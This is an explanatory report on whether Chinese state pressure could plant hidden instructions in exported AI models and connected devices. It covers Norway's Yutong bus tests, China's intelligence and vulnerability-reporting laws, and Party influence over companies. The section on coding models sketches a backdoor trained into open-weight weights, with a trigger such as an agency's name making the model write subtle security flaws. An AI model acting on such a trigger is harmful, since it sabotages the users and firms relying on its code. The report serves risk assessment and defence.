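# State control over Chinese AI products and the detection of hidden instructions in deployed systems

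## What a hidden outside instruction is and where it could enter a product

Chinese companies sell AI models, hosted AI services and internet-connected devices in most parts of the world. The party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs, has legal and informal ways of getting these companies to cooperate. Governments and customers abroad have therefore begun to ask whether a product they own could act on orders they know nothing about. For example, a city bus might stop when someone in another country sends a command, or a coding assistant might insert a weakness into the software it writes. Both products would be following a covert external instruction, which is a command or built-in rule that serves someone other than the product's owner and that nobody has disclosed to the owner.

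Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone-network equipment, made this a public question. In 2012 the US House intelligence committee warned that equipment from Huawei and its rival ZTE posed a direct threat to American networks. Rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China recounted this history in a joint report on Chinese AI in November 2026. Officials had feared espionage and, worse, a wartime kill switch, a command that shuts the network down. Yet Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, finds no publicly confirmed case in which a state spied through a Huawei backdoor (a deliberately hidden way to gain access to a system or change its behaviour), even though British specialists had spent years inspecting the company's code.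 Classified evidence may exist, but on the public record Washington acted because of what the equipment could be used to do.

Chinese AI developers have revived the argument by giving their models away. Most of them publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds, and anyone with enough hardware can download such an open-weight model and run it privately. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models; no other family had as many. On OpenRouter, an American service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models, 60% of American token requests in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*. (A token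 is the unit of text that a model processes.)

OpenRouter's customers are developers who shop around, so its figures are a poor guide to the whole market. The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) put the Chinese share there at about 48% of requests in the second week of October. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* (2026), relaying CNBC, put it at 73% of tokens in early December, though the increase may be due as much to a different way of counting as to growth. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank cited in the same article, American models had 81% of AI app downloads in the third quarter. But OpenRouter's figures also exclude companies that run downloaded models on their own machines, including some large ones. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that Airbnb handles about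 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts through customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, and that DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families.

### Four things that are not covert instructions

A disclosed political restriction is the easiest thing to confuse with a hidden instruction. Chinese law sets political limits on what AI services may answer, and a chatbot that declines to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen killings is following a public rule. The House Select Committee conflated the two when it charged that DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, "covertly manipulates" its results "as required by Chinese law", in the wording of HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. It is fair to complain that an app does not label the answers the rule has shaped, but a buyer can read the rule and test for it. A rule that appeared in no law and gave customers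 in Taiwan worse answers, for example, would be covert.

Lawful access to stored data is a separate risk from hidden instructions. A hosted service runs the model on the provider's servers, so the provider receives whatever customers type and may keep it. The authorities where the provider operates can demand those records, in China under the National Intelligence Law among others. The committee also alleged that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure with ties to a Chinese military company. That would be serious if true, but it requires no hidden instruction, since officials could read the logs even if the model answered every question honestly. Airbnb and DoorDash can keep what their customers type off Chinese servers by running the model themselves, though this would not remove any hidden instruction in its weights.

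A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, whether or not anyone intended it. In *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, Ruter, Oslo's public transport authority, reports that experts it commissioned found several vulnerabilities in a Chinese software-update platform that serves the bus maker Yutong and other clients. The experts told the provider, which has since fixed the flaws. Software from every country has such flaws, and code contains little evidence of whether a flaw was deliberate. A programmer who wanted a backdoor could write one that looks like an ordinary mistake, and an inspector could find it without being able to tell why it was there.

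Documented remote maintenance can give a vendor as much power as a backdoor would. Many vendors send over-the-air updates, which are new software delivered to a device through a network. OKDIARIO's *Norway tested a Chinese-built bus inside a mountain* notes that General Motors' OnStar service can also stop a stolen car from restarting or slow it to idle speed, and the company tells its customers so. When the access is public like this, a covert instruction would be one to use it in a way the owner never agreed to, and reading the manual cannot rule that out.

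### The parts of a product and who can change them

A connected AI product is an assembly, and its buyer controls less of it than the word "owner" suggests.

| Part | What it is | Who can change it after sale |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | The company that designs the product and sells it under its name, often with components from many suppliers | Its shareholders, its managers and the state it operates under; the customer has no say |
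| Chips | The processors and radio parts on which the software runs | Almost nobody, short of physically replacing them |
| Firmware | Low-level software stored in the device, which starts it and drives parts such as a battery or a camera | The maker or the component's supplier, through an update; the owner only if the maker allows it |
| Update server | The computer from which devices fetch new software | Whoever runs it, which may be a contractor, and anyone who breaks into it |
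| Cloud service | Remote computers that store the product's data or do its computing, including hosted AI models | The provider, at any moment, without touching the customer's equipment |
| Model weights | The file of numbers that determines how the AI model responds | The provider, on a hosted service; for a downloaded copy, only the person who holds it |

The update server matters most for devices, since whoever controls it can replace the firmware after it has been inspected. Many devices also send data back to their vendor automatically (telemetry), and the same connection may also carry commands in. A buyer can avoid these routes by choosing a version without the connections. Singapore's transport authority says that its existing Yutong buses do not support over-the-air updates and that nobody can control them remotely, according to The Straits Times' *China's bus giant Yutong wants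 to win the world over*. Norway has buses from the same maker with the connection in place, so the maker's nationality alone does not determine whether a route exists.

Model weights differ from everything else in the table. Sharma argues that a downloaded weight file is "genuinely unlike a Huawei switch" because the vendor gives up control of it on release. The file is a set of numbers and cannot open a network connection by itself, but the software around it can, and some file formats can carry executable code along with the numbers. Stanford computer scientist James Landay raised a broader worry in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, saying that "we might not know what's in there". An open-weight release can disclose less than an open-source one because the developer releases the finished weights but may withhold the training data and development history.

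### Five conditions

Before a hidden instruction can do any harm on behalf of the party-state, five conditions have to hold together:

1. The state wants the effect enough to ask for it.
2. The company, or someone inside it with the right access, complies.
3. A technical route exists from that person to the product in use.
4. The effect is useful to whoever ordered it.
5. Nobody notices, at least until the instruction has done its work.

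All five conditions must hold, so the probability of the complete chain is *p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅*, where *p₁* is the probability of the first condition and each later *p* is the probability of that condition given the ones before it. The product can never exceed the smallest of the five. If each is one half, it is about 3%; if each is nine tenths, it is about 59%. Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities, and even a small probability of a paralysed transport system may still justify precautions. The arithmetic mainly helps prevent the common mistake of proving one condition and treating the whole chain as proven. OKDIARIO's headline on the Norwegian test used the phrase "hidden kill switch", but the article described a cellular connection for updates and diagnostics and gave no evidence of sabotage.

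Some of what worries governments about Chinese AI falls outside the chain. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, distinguishes cases in which the Party directly uses an AI system from the leverage that comes with wide adoption, which can grow "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". This dependence may be the larger problem, as Sharma thinks it was with Huawei, but inspectors won't find it by examining a product's files.

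### A city bus that accepts remote updates

In 2025 Ruter tested two electric buses inside a mountain, where outside radio signals could not reach them. One was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL, which cannot receive software over the air. The other was a new Yutong, which can. The manufacturer has direct digital access to each Yutong bus for updates and diagnostics, and a Romanian SIM card connects the mobile network to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could "in theory" stop the bus or leave it inoperable. The onboard cameras had no internet connection.

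Yutong called remote control technically impossible. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said that it updates a bus only with the operator's explicit approval, and that the updates cover comfort, interface and diagnostic functions, not the vehicle's controls. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as control. In an Associated Press report carried by Newsday, the Danish transit agency Movia cited Norwegian advisers who said that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus. Ruter agrees that nobody can drive it remotely, but stopping a bus takes much less control than driving it. Ruter's engineers examined the vehicle itself to see what the SIM card could reach, and according to OKDIARIO the authority said that Yutong's clarifications left its main technical findings unchanged. The technical route very probably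 exists, at least for this model in this configuration.

RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, suggests that an outside actor could disable public transport to weaken a country before an attack or to test its defences. Stopping one bus would do neither, but Ruter runs about 300 Yutong buses, and stopping them all on the same morning might.

The mountain test could not show whether Beijing has ever wanted this or whether Yutong would go along. Yutong has strong commercial reasons to refuse such a request, or at least to dread it. It sold 17,149 buses abroad in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*, and its foreign revenue exceeded its domestic revenue that year. One proven shutdown would put much of that trade at risk. War would change this calculation for both the company and the state. An audit that Movia commissioned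 from the accountancy firm EY in 2026 gave Yutong top marks on several benchmarks, including compliance with United Nations cybersecurity standards and management of software updates. Good processes lower the chance of an outside hacker getting in, but they are weaker evidence of what the company would do under orders.

A hidden command to stop a fleet of buses has to stay secret only until it takes effect. Everyone will notice the stopped buses, but by then the damage is done. Ruter is trying to block such commands before they reach the bus. Bus-News' *Ruter examines cybersecurity risks in Chinese electric buses* explains that the bus has a single link to the outside, so the operator can disconnect it by removing the SIM card. Ruter is also adding a delay so that it can inspect updates before the bus receives them.

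### A coding model on a company's own servers

It is ordinary for a software firm to download a Chinese open-weight coding model and run it on its own servers. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reported that Anysphere built Composer 2, the coding model in its Cursor programming tool, on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It also reported that Anysphere has told the House committees it is exploring a phase-out because of "geopolitical risk". A programmer who uses such a product may not know whose model it is built on.

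The state would want foreign companies to use software with security holes. But the developer would have to comply before releasing the model, because it cannot reach a firm's copy afterwards. The only way to do this through the weights is to train the model so that a trigger, such as a phrase or a date, activates otherwise dormant behaviour. Researchers have planted such triggers in their own models. The trigger works without a connection to China, so disconnecting the server from the internet would not remove it. The developer could also add a trigger to each new version the firm downloads.

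This example looks less useful to an attacker than the bus. The developer may not know who is running its model; Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid them nothing. Nobody can send the model a command at a chosen time. A trigger could work around this by responding to something in the code itself, such as the name of a government agency, and making the model write a subtle security flaw there. Someone would still have to learn that the flaw had reached a live system, get to that system and exploit the flaw before a reviewer corrected it. The model is more dangerous if it can run commands as well as suggest text, because it could then copy files or open a connection directly. DoorDash says it treats its models' outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, which limits the damage whether or not a trigger exists.

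DoorDash also checks model files against cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that the firm has the file the developer published, but not what the developer trained into it. Reading the numbers that make up the model does not help much either, when Kimi K3, Moonshot's newer model, has 2.8 trillion of them. The House committees concluded that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Uren found this part of their report "a bit handwavy", since the same is true of any AI system. He has a point, because the difficulty of looking inside a model is not evidence that something is hidden there.

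The firm has one advantage over Ruter. A downloaded model file does not change, and researchers anywhere can examine an identical copy for as long as they like, so a single discovery would reveal the trigger to every user. Nobody can examine a hostile bus update in advance in the same way, because it may not exist until the day someone sends it. Replacing the model after such a discovery would take longer, since DoorDash estimates that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system.

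## What Chinese law can require of a technology company

Governments that warn against Chinese technology usually cite Chinese statutes. *Lawfare by proxy*, an analysis by Sinopsis, a Czech research project on China, says one reason is that an official can point to a published law more easily than explain how the Party works or release classified evidence. The statutes oblige companies to help the security services, but they are much less clear about what help an agency may demand and whether the duty applies to companies abroad. Both points affect whether a bus maker or an AI developer would have to obey an order to plant something in its product.

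### The National Intelligence Law

The National Intelligence Law took effect on 28 June 2017, and legislators amended it in 2018. It was the first official authorisation of intelligence work in the People's Republic, according to the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*. The law names no agency. Article 5 covers the state security organs, the intelligence units of the police and military intelligence, so a demand could come from any of them. Five other articles come up most often in arguments about technology companies. The wording here follows an English version of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017):

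- Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they know about it.
- Article 8 requires intelligence work itself to follow the law, respect human rights and safeguard the legitimate rights and interests of individuals and organisations.
- Article 10 lets the agencies use the "necessary methods, means and channels" to work at home and abroad.
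- Article 14 lets the agencies require organisations and citizens to provide "necessary support, assistance and cooperation".
- Article 18 lets the agencies ask customs and border inspectors to exempt them from inspection.

Article 14 is the most important provision because it gives an agency the power to invoke the general duty stated in Article 7. Neither article lists the kinds of help an agency may demand, names the official who must approve a demand or gives a company a way to contest one before complying. Article 18 is often cited in warnings, but it is narrower than they suggest. It would let an agency take equipment, including equipment it had altered, past Chinese customs. It gives the agency no power over the manufacturer and does not bind customs officers in other countries.

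Several less-noticed articles are more specific. Under Article 16, officers with the right approvals may enter restricted premises, question people and examine or take files. Article 17 allows them to requisition an organisation's vehicles, communications equipment and buildings and, if necessary, to set up their own equipment there. They must restore everything afterwards and compensate for losses. Read literally, Article 17 would let an agency install a machine in a vendor's server room without asking the vendor's engineers to write any code, though the article seems intended for temporary field operations.

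Under Article 28 of the law, anyone who obstructs intelligence work faces disciplinary action at work, a warning or up to 15 days' detention, and prosecution if the conduct is a crime. Article 29 sets similar penalties for leaking secrets about intelligence work, so an engineer who told a customer about an improper order would take a legal risk. Article 27 allows people to report agencies that exceed their powers and forbids retaliation against those who do. But the complaint goes to another state body, and nothing in the law suspends the order during the investigation. *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017) calls the security obligations that the law creates "ill-defined and open-ended".

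### Duties to hand over data and give technical support

The duty to help existed before 2017. The 2015 National Security Law required citizens and organisations to give "necessary support and assistance" to state security, police and relevant military organs, according to a summary by China Justice Observer, a legal information site. Later statutes added more specific duties for companies that run networks or hold data.

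The Cybersecurity Law obliges network operators to provide "technical support and assistance" to the police and state security when those agencies lawfully protect national security or investigate crimes. Older commentary calls this provision Article 28, but it became Article 30 when amendments took effect on 1 January 2026, as shown in *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), an annotated translation from Georgetown University's CSET. The law firm Greenberg Traurig found in *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* that operators' obligations under this article are unchanged.

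Article 30 applies to network operators, which the law defines as the owners and managers of networks and the providers of network services. DeepSeek plainly qualifies when it runs its own chatbot, and a bus maker probably does when it runs the servers that send updates to its vehicles. A company has a better argument that the article does not cover selling hardware or publishing model weights for others to run. Article 2 limits the law to networks within mainland China.

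*Safeguarding Our Future*, a 2023 bulletin from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, describes the Cybersecurity Law as requiring that intelligence services have access to data stored in China. The text of the law does not go that far. Article 39 requires operators of critical infrastructure to keep certain data in the country, and Article 30 requires operators to help with investigations. Together, these articles come close to what the bulletin describes, but this is an inference. The bulletin includes a warning not to rely on it for legal analysis, which people often omit when they quote it.

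Article 35 of the 2021 Data Security Law lets police and state security agencies collect data when they need it to protect national security or investigate crimes, and it requires organisations and individuals to cooperate. The agencies must go through "strict" approval procedures, but the article leaves the details to other state rules. Under Article 48, a company that refuses can be fined up to 500,000 yuan, about $74,000. That is trivial for a large company, so if large companies obey, they probably have other reasons.

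Article 35 clearly covers chat logs and telemetry. It may also cover the secret digital keys that vendors use to sign updates, since a key is itself data. Devices accept an update only if its signature matches, so an agency that obtained the key could sign its own update, although it would still need a way to deliver it to the device. Nobody has shown that the authorities have used the article this way, and its wording suggests evidence-gathering more than sabotage.

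Under Article 26 of the revised Counter-Espionage Law of 2023, state security officers may also inspect and take a company's documents, data and other items with approval from the head of a city-level state security office. A company that refuses faces penalties under the Data Security Law. Article 7 requires enterprises to guard against and stop espionage (English text in China Daily, *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2023).

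For hidden instructions, the law's effect on secrecy may matter more than its inspection powers. According to ODNI, the revision widened the definition of espionage from state secrets and intelligence to any documents, data, materials or items related to national security, and left those terms undefined. A security researcher in China who found a suspicious function in a product and sent the files abroad would have to worry that this counted as espionage. In *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for Sweden's national knowledge centre on China, Carlsson (2025) expects the secrecy rules to discourage companies from investigating their suppliers thoroughly, because it is hard to know in advance what they will find.

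### The rules on reporting software flaws

China's 2021 rules on security vulnerabilities could let an intelligence service learn about a serious flaw in a company's product before customers have fixed it. The service would then not need the company to build a backdoor. The rules apply even to companies that have done nothing wrong.

Since 1 September 2021, a company that provides hardware or software in China has had to report any security flaw in its product to a Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) platform within two days of learning about it. MIIT issued the rules jointly with the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security. The report must give the product's name, model and version, and describe the flaw's technical characteristics, potential harm and extent. The platform passes the information to a notification centre under the Ministry of Public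 Security and to CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team.

The two-day deadline applies only to reporting a flaw to the government. The company must also fix the flaw promptly, but many repairs take weeks, and customers often take longer to install them. The state will therefore usually know about a flaw while products in use are still open to attack. The rules generally bar anyone from publishing a flaw before the vendor has a fix, and they bar anyone from giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreigners other than the product's vendor. Security researchers everywhere commonly wait for a fix before publishing, but compulsory early notice to the government is much less common. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act also requires rapid reports to authorities, but only for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

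Officials have enforced the system beyond what its rules require. In late 2021 a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud discovered a critical flaw in Log4j, free software that millions of servers use, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. Chinese media reported that MIIT then suspended Alibaba Cloud from a partnership on its vulnerability platform for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly. Log4j was not Alibaba's product, and the rules only encourage people who find flaws in other vendors' products to report them to the state. Chinese companies will have understood that the ministry expects to hear about such flaws first, or at least at the same time.

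*Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 paper by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, traced where companies' vulnerability reports can go, using Chinese regulations, government websites and the membership lists of official vulnerability databases. MIIT shares reports with CNCERT, which runs a database with outside partners. Those partners included a regional office of the Ministry of State Security's 13th Bureau, a technical branch of China's main civilian intelligence agency, as well as a security company and a university with ties to military hacking. Cary and Del Rosso concluded that the Ministry of State Security, which is responsible for much of China's foreign hacking, can see flaws that companies must report for the sake of public safety.

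Their evidence shows that a channel exists but gives little indication of what has passed through it. They did not identify a flaw that a company reported under the rules and that Chinese hackers then used before a fix was available. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules probably helped explain why Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws. That is plausible, but the hackers were skilled at finding such flaws long before 2021, and their use of them can rise for other reasons. An outsider would also struggle to tell whether hackers learned of a flaw from a leaked report or found it themselves, since two competent teams often find the same bug. The membership lists are still good evidence that the security ministry has access to unpatched flaws, which it has an obvious reason to use.

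In the Norwegian bus tests, Ruter's experts told a Chinese provider about flaws in its update platform. If the rules covered that platform, the provider had to report the flaws to MIIT within two days. By responsibly telling the provider, Ruter may have informed the Chinese state of the flaws.

### The dispute over Article 7

Under a broad reading of the National Intelligence Law, every Chinese person and company must spy on request, without limit. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024) calls cooperation under Article 7 "a requirement for all Chinese everywhere" and concludes that governments should treat all Chinese citizens and companies as potential intelligence collectors. ODNI is more careful but similarly says the law creates "affirmative" legal responsibilities for Chinese and foreign entities to give China's intelligence agencies access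 or to collaborate with them.

Jeremy Daum, a lawyer at Yale who founded the translation site China Law Translate, reads Article 7 more narrowly. He sees it as a general duty within a statute mostly concerned with protecting China against foreign threats, and does not think it turns every citizen into an agent. Some of the text supports this reading. Article 7 requires help "in accordance with the law", and Article 8 extends legal protection to the people and companies whose help the agencies want. Article 11 defines what the agencies collect as information on acts that endanger China's security and interests, committed by foreign organisations and individuals or by people working with or for them. A demand to sabotage a peaceful customer's buses would not fit that definition well.

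Other parts of the same law weaken the defensive reading. Article 2 gives intelligence work the job of informing major national decisions and protecting economic development and "other important national interests", which could include almost anything. Article 10 provides for the agencies to work abroad. Tanner described the law in the subtitle of his article as a shift from defence to offence. Carlsson adds that Chinese security statutes leave "national interests" undefined, so an agency can easily describe a foreign target as a threat. For instance, officials in Beijing would be unlikely to find that description strange in a dispute over a transport system in a country that was arming Taiwan.

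In May 2018 two lawyers for Huawei from Zhong Lun, a Beijing firm, submitted a declaration to the US Federal Communications Commission, which was considering limits on Huawei's access to subsidised American networks. They supported Huawei's position that the Chinese authorities could not compel it to install backdoors, eavesdropping facilities or other spyware in its equipment. According to a copy of a Financial Times article, their opinion ran to 37 pages, and Beijing has repeatedly made the similar claim that Huawei has no obligation to help with intelligence gathering in its overseas business.

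Huawei then had the London firm Clifford Chance review the Zhong Lun opinion. The review has never been made public, but Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, read it and found it generally agreed with Zhong Lun, according to Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*. Huawei presented the review abroad as independent legal advice, but Sinopsis, whose researchers also saw it, quotes a disclaimer telling readers not to treat it as a legal opinion on Chinese law. The review therefore added little weight to the argument two Chinese lawyers had already made.

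Sinopsis also points out that one of the Zhong Lun authors was a Party member whom official bodies had honoured as outstanding. Many lawyers at large Chinese firms are Party members, and his membership does not make his argument wrong. But the opinion is weaker evidence than a similar opinion from elsewhere would be. Chinese lawyers who openly challenge the Party risk losing their licences or going to prison, so a Beijing lawyer who thought that the state could order backdoors would have had good reason not to tell an American regulator.

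Clarke rejected the Zhong Lun declaration in an analysis of more than ten pages. His main objection, in comments reproduced in *Huawei - Taking a Fall, Hoping for a Call*, is that the Chinese government can pressure a company in many ways besides prosecution and "does not recognize any limits to government power". This objection does not depend on any article of the law. According to the same piece, Chinese law also leaves open what provincial and local governments might demand from a company. Knowing the exact extent of an agency's powers is of limited use to a foreign customer if no court will stop the agency from exceeding them.

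Most writers on both sides accept some version of the view that the law is not the source of the state's power over companies. Daum called his 2024 essay *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why It Doesn't Matter*. Carlsson traces the duty to cooperate to power relations and custom that predate the law. The Cipher Brief article, which starts from the law's sweeping effect, concludes that repealing it would change little because the Party puts itself above the law. If repeal would change little, Article 7 cannot be what makes Chinese companies a risk. It is better evidence of what officials expect from companies than of why they obey.

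In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Cory (2026) emphasizes that China has no independent judiciary that can review the state's access to data and no transparency requirement that would reveal when access occurs. Cory also concedes that public evidence cannot settle whether Beijing deliberately uses Chinese companies' foreign business to gather data. These gaps in oversight explain why a company could not easily refuse an order, and help explain why outsiders see so few orders, if any exist. The absence of known cases is therefore less reassuring than it would be in a country with published court rulings, though it still offers some reassurance because defectors, leaks or foreign investigators could have revealed a case.

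### Whether the law authorises hidden functions in exports

None of the provisions above expressly authorises an agency to order a company to put a hidden function in an exported product, so the claim that Chinese law "requires backdoors" misdescribes the text. Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law prohibits providers of network products and services from installing malicious programs, and Article 62 sets fines of up to 500,000 yuan for those who persist or cause harm.

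Huawei's defenders rely on the law's silence, but that silence is less conclusive in China than in a legal system where officials may do only what a statute permits and courts hold them to it. A Chinese agency could cite the broad wording of Article 14 of the National Intelligence Law and argue that a modified update was "necessary support" for a lawful operation. A company could reply that the ban on malicious programs forbids it to comply. No independent judge would choose between the arguments, and the company would have to make its case to officials in secret.

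The ban on malicious programs may also do little for customers abroad, because Article 2 limits the Cybersecurity Law to networks in mainland China. Lawyers for a Chinese exporter can use that limit to argue that the duty of technical support does not extend to a network in Oslo, but by the same argument the ban may not protect that network either.

The reach of the National Intelligence Law is wider and less certain. A draft published in May 2017 listed the bodies that had to cooperate, including enterprises, while the final text simply refers to organisations. Carlsson thinks the change was meant to include organisations of every kind. On her reading, the law covers the Chinese offices of foreign companies but not their parent companies abroad. It can extend further for Chinese groups, because nothing in it excludes a Chinese parent's foreign subsidiaries. The parent could pass an agency's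 instructions to a subsidiary, and could make compliance easier by placing Chinese citizens in its management. The text does not address this question directly, and no court has confirmed the interpretation.

In 2019 Zhang Yesui, then a vice-minister of foreign affairs, acknowledged that organisations and citizens must assist intelligence work but added that China asks its companies to "strictly abide by local laws" abroad, according to the Financial Times. This assurance has some diplomatic value because a proven violation would embarrass the Chinese government. However, it doesn't bind the security services, and the statute contains no exemption for business overseas.

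In many cases a subsidiary's legal status will not matter, because the people who can change the product often work in China for the parent company. Yutong can have a Norwegian importer that fully obeys Norwegian law and still prepare its updates at its headquarters in Zhengzhou. Moonshot AI trains its models in China before anyone abroad downloads them. An agency that wanted a change would speak to the engineers in China, who are within reach of Chinese law and officials whatever the terms of the overseas contract. Moving update servers to Europe would help only if the staff who control the servers and signing keys moved too, and the parent could not overrule them.

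Article 7 also affects foreign vendors, because its duty applies to citizens, including, on Carlsson's reading, those who live abroad. ODNI warns that China may compel the Chinese employees of American firms in China to assist, and a Western carmaker that develops software in Shanghai shares part of this risk. But a duty to answer requests is not evidence that anyone has made one, or that a Chinese employee is an agent. The Cipher Brief article's advice to treat all Chinese citizens as potential collectors is weak on this point.

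### Compelled help in the United States and Australia

Democracies also compel technology companies to help their intelligence services, and some of their laws are more explicit than China's. Hawes (2022), in *Huawei*, a paper for an Australian institute that researches relations with China, calls the espionage claims against Huawei vague and poorly substantiated. He also says that the United States, Australia and their closest intelligence partners have deliberately prevented full encryption of network data, and that this leaves networks open to hostile governments as well.

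Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, in the version Congress passed in 2024, requires communications providers to help the government collect the messages of foreigners outside the country. The government issues directives to the providers in secret. A special court approves the overall procedures each year, and a provider can ask that court to set a directive aside. Yahoo challenged directives under an earlier law in 2007, but it lost after a secret review and had to comply. The government had threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. The public learned most of the details only in 2014, when the court's records were unsealed.

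An order to write new code has met more resistance. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order under the All Writs Act, a general statute from 1789, requiring Apple to write software that would weaken the passcode protection on a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, published its reasons and contested the order. The FBI withdrew after someone else unlocked the phone, so no higher court decided whether the government can compel a company to weaken its own product. A Chinese company would find it very hard to fight the Ministry of State Security in public this way.

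Australia went further in its Assistance and Access Act of 2018. The attorney-general, with the approval of the communications minister, can issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to build a new means of helping the police or intelligence services. The Act therefore expressly authorises orders to change a product, which Chinese statutes do not expressly authorise. It also applies to foreign companies with users in Australia. Notices cannot require a "systemic weakness", which roughly means one that affects a whole class of technology and not just a particular target. Critics have long called this definition unclear. A company can ask for a technical expert and a retired judge to assess a notice before it takes effect, and can challenge it in court. However, no judge has to approve a notice beforehand, and disclosing one without authorisation can bring up to five years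 in prison.

Secrecy is thus common to all three countries. But in the United States and Australia, unlike in China, a company can take its objection to an order to someone outside the executive, and legislators and journalists can find out at least in outline how the government uses the power. Cory draws the same contrast between American legal process and Chinese state access, though he describes the American side more favourably than the Yahoo case suggests.

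These protections mainly benefit the company and people in its own country. A Norwegian transport authority that buys American software has little standing before the American surveillance court, and Section 702 was written to target foreigners. Under the American system, the authority has a better chance that a company will resist an abusive order and that the order will eventually become public, but it has no right to know about the order when the company receives it.

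## How the Party and the state influence companies without a legal order

Chinese officials can influence a company without citing the intelligence law, because they grant its licences, provide some of its funding and can discourage its scientists from travelling. They do not have to put a request in writing, and often they do not have to make one, since managers who have watched other companies get into trouble can guess what officials want. This influence clearly shapes what Chinese companies do at home, but it is harder to establish whether it could lead one to hide something in a product sold abroad.

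### Party committees and golden shares

The Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation in any company with three or more full Party members, and the Company Law requires the company to support its activities. At the end of 2017 the Party's personnel department counted such organisations in about 1.9 million private companies, 73% of the total. In a state-owned company the Party committee discusses and decides major business questions. In a private company the Party organisation's formal duties are to promote Party policy, supervise compliance with the law and lead the trade union, and it has no formal veto over products.

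A company's Party committee may be most useful to officials because of its members. Party members swear to carry out the Party's decisions and keep its secrets, and the Party can discipline them independently of their employer. An official who wanted a reliable engineer with access to an update server could ask the committee for a name. Outsiders don't know whether this happens. The US House intelligence committee complained in 2012 that Huawei admitted having a Party committee but would not explain what it did or who sat on it.

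*Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt, 2021) examines how listed companies changed their charters between 2015 and 2018, when the Party was pressing state-owned companies to give it a formal role. Only about 6% of private companies added Party provisions, and most of those chose symbolic wording and avoided clauses that would give the Party committee a say in decisions or appointments. This is fairly good evidence that most Party committees in private companies do not run operations. But a charter shows only formal powers, and a quiet request to one engineer would not depend on them.

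A golden share is a small stake that carries unusually large rights, such as a board seat, which an ordinary shareholder with 1% could not expect. In April 2021 a state-controlled company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. It chose Wu Shugang, an official from the internet regulator. The director votes on strategy, investment plans and senior appointments, according to the Financial Times. In January 2023 a similar state entity took 1% of Guangzhou Lujiao, an Alibaba subsidiary, and also appointed a director.

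A director can ask for documents, learn about plans early and object before the company acts. Officials have mostly bought these shares in subsidiaries that run news, video and social media services in China, because they care most about political content on such services. TikTok, ByteDance's app for users abroad, says the stake has no bearing on its operations. The share does not give the state voting rights in ByteDance's other companies, but this matters less if the same executives run the domestic and foreign businesses, since the director can raise any subject with them.

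### Money, licences and travel

The House committees say that leading Chinese AI developers are running heavy losses with support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Zhipu, a Beijing developer that uses the name Z.ai abroad, raised money in March 2025 from investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. An investor can ask for information, and it can refuse to join the next funding round, which is a serious threat to a company that loses money. But a city fund usually wants local offices, jobs and tax revenue, and has no obvious reason to want a hidden trigger in a model.

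Some subsidies have explicit conditions. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. Those that used Nvidia's chips did not qualify.

Licences give officials a simpler way to influence a company. A developer needs government approval before it offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, and other permits for services such as news and video. Regulators can also summon executives to a meeting, list their complaints and leave the company to work out the remedy. On 2 November 2020 four financial regulators summoned Jack Ma and two executives of Ant Group, the payments company he founded. The next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share sale, which would have been the largest in the world.

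Companies sometimes offer more than regulators have asked for. In April 2018 regulators ordered ByteDance to close a joke-sharing app. The next day ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised and promised to strengthen Party work across the whole company, build "socialist core values" into its technology and expand its content review team from 6,000 people to 10,000.

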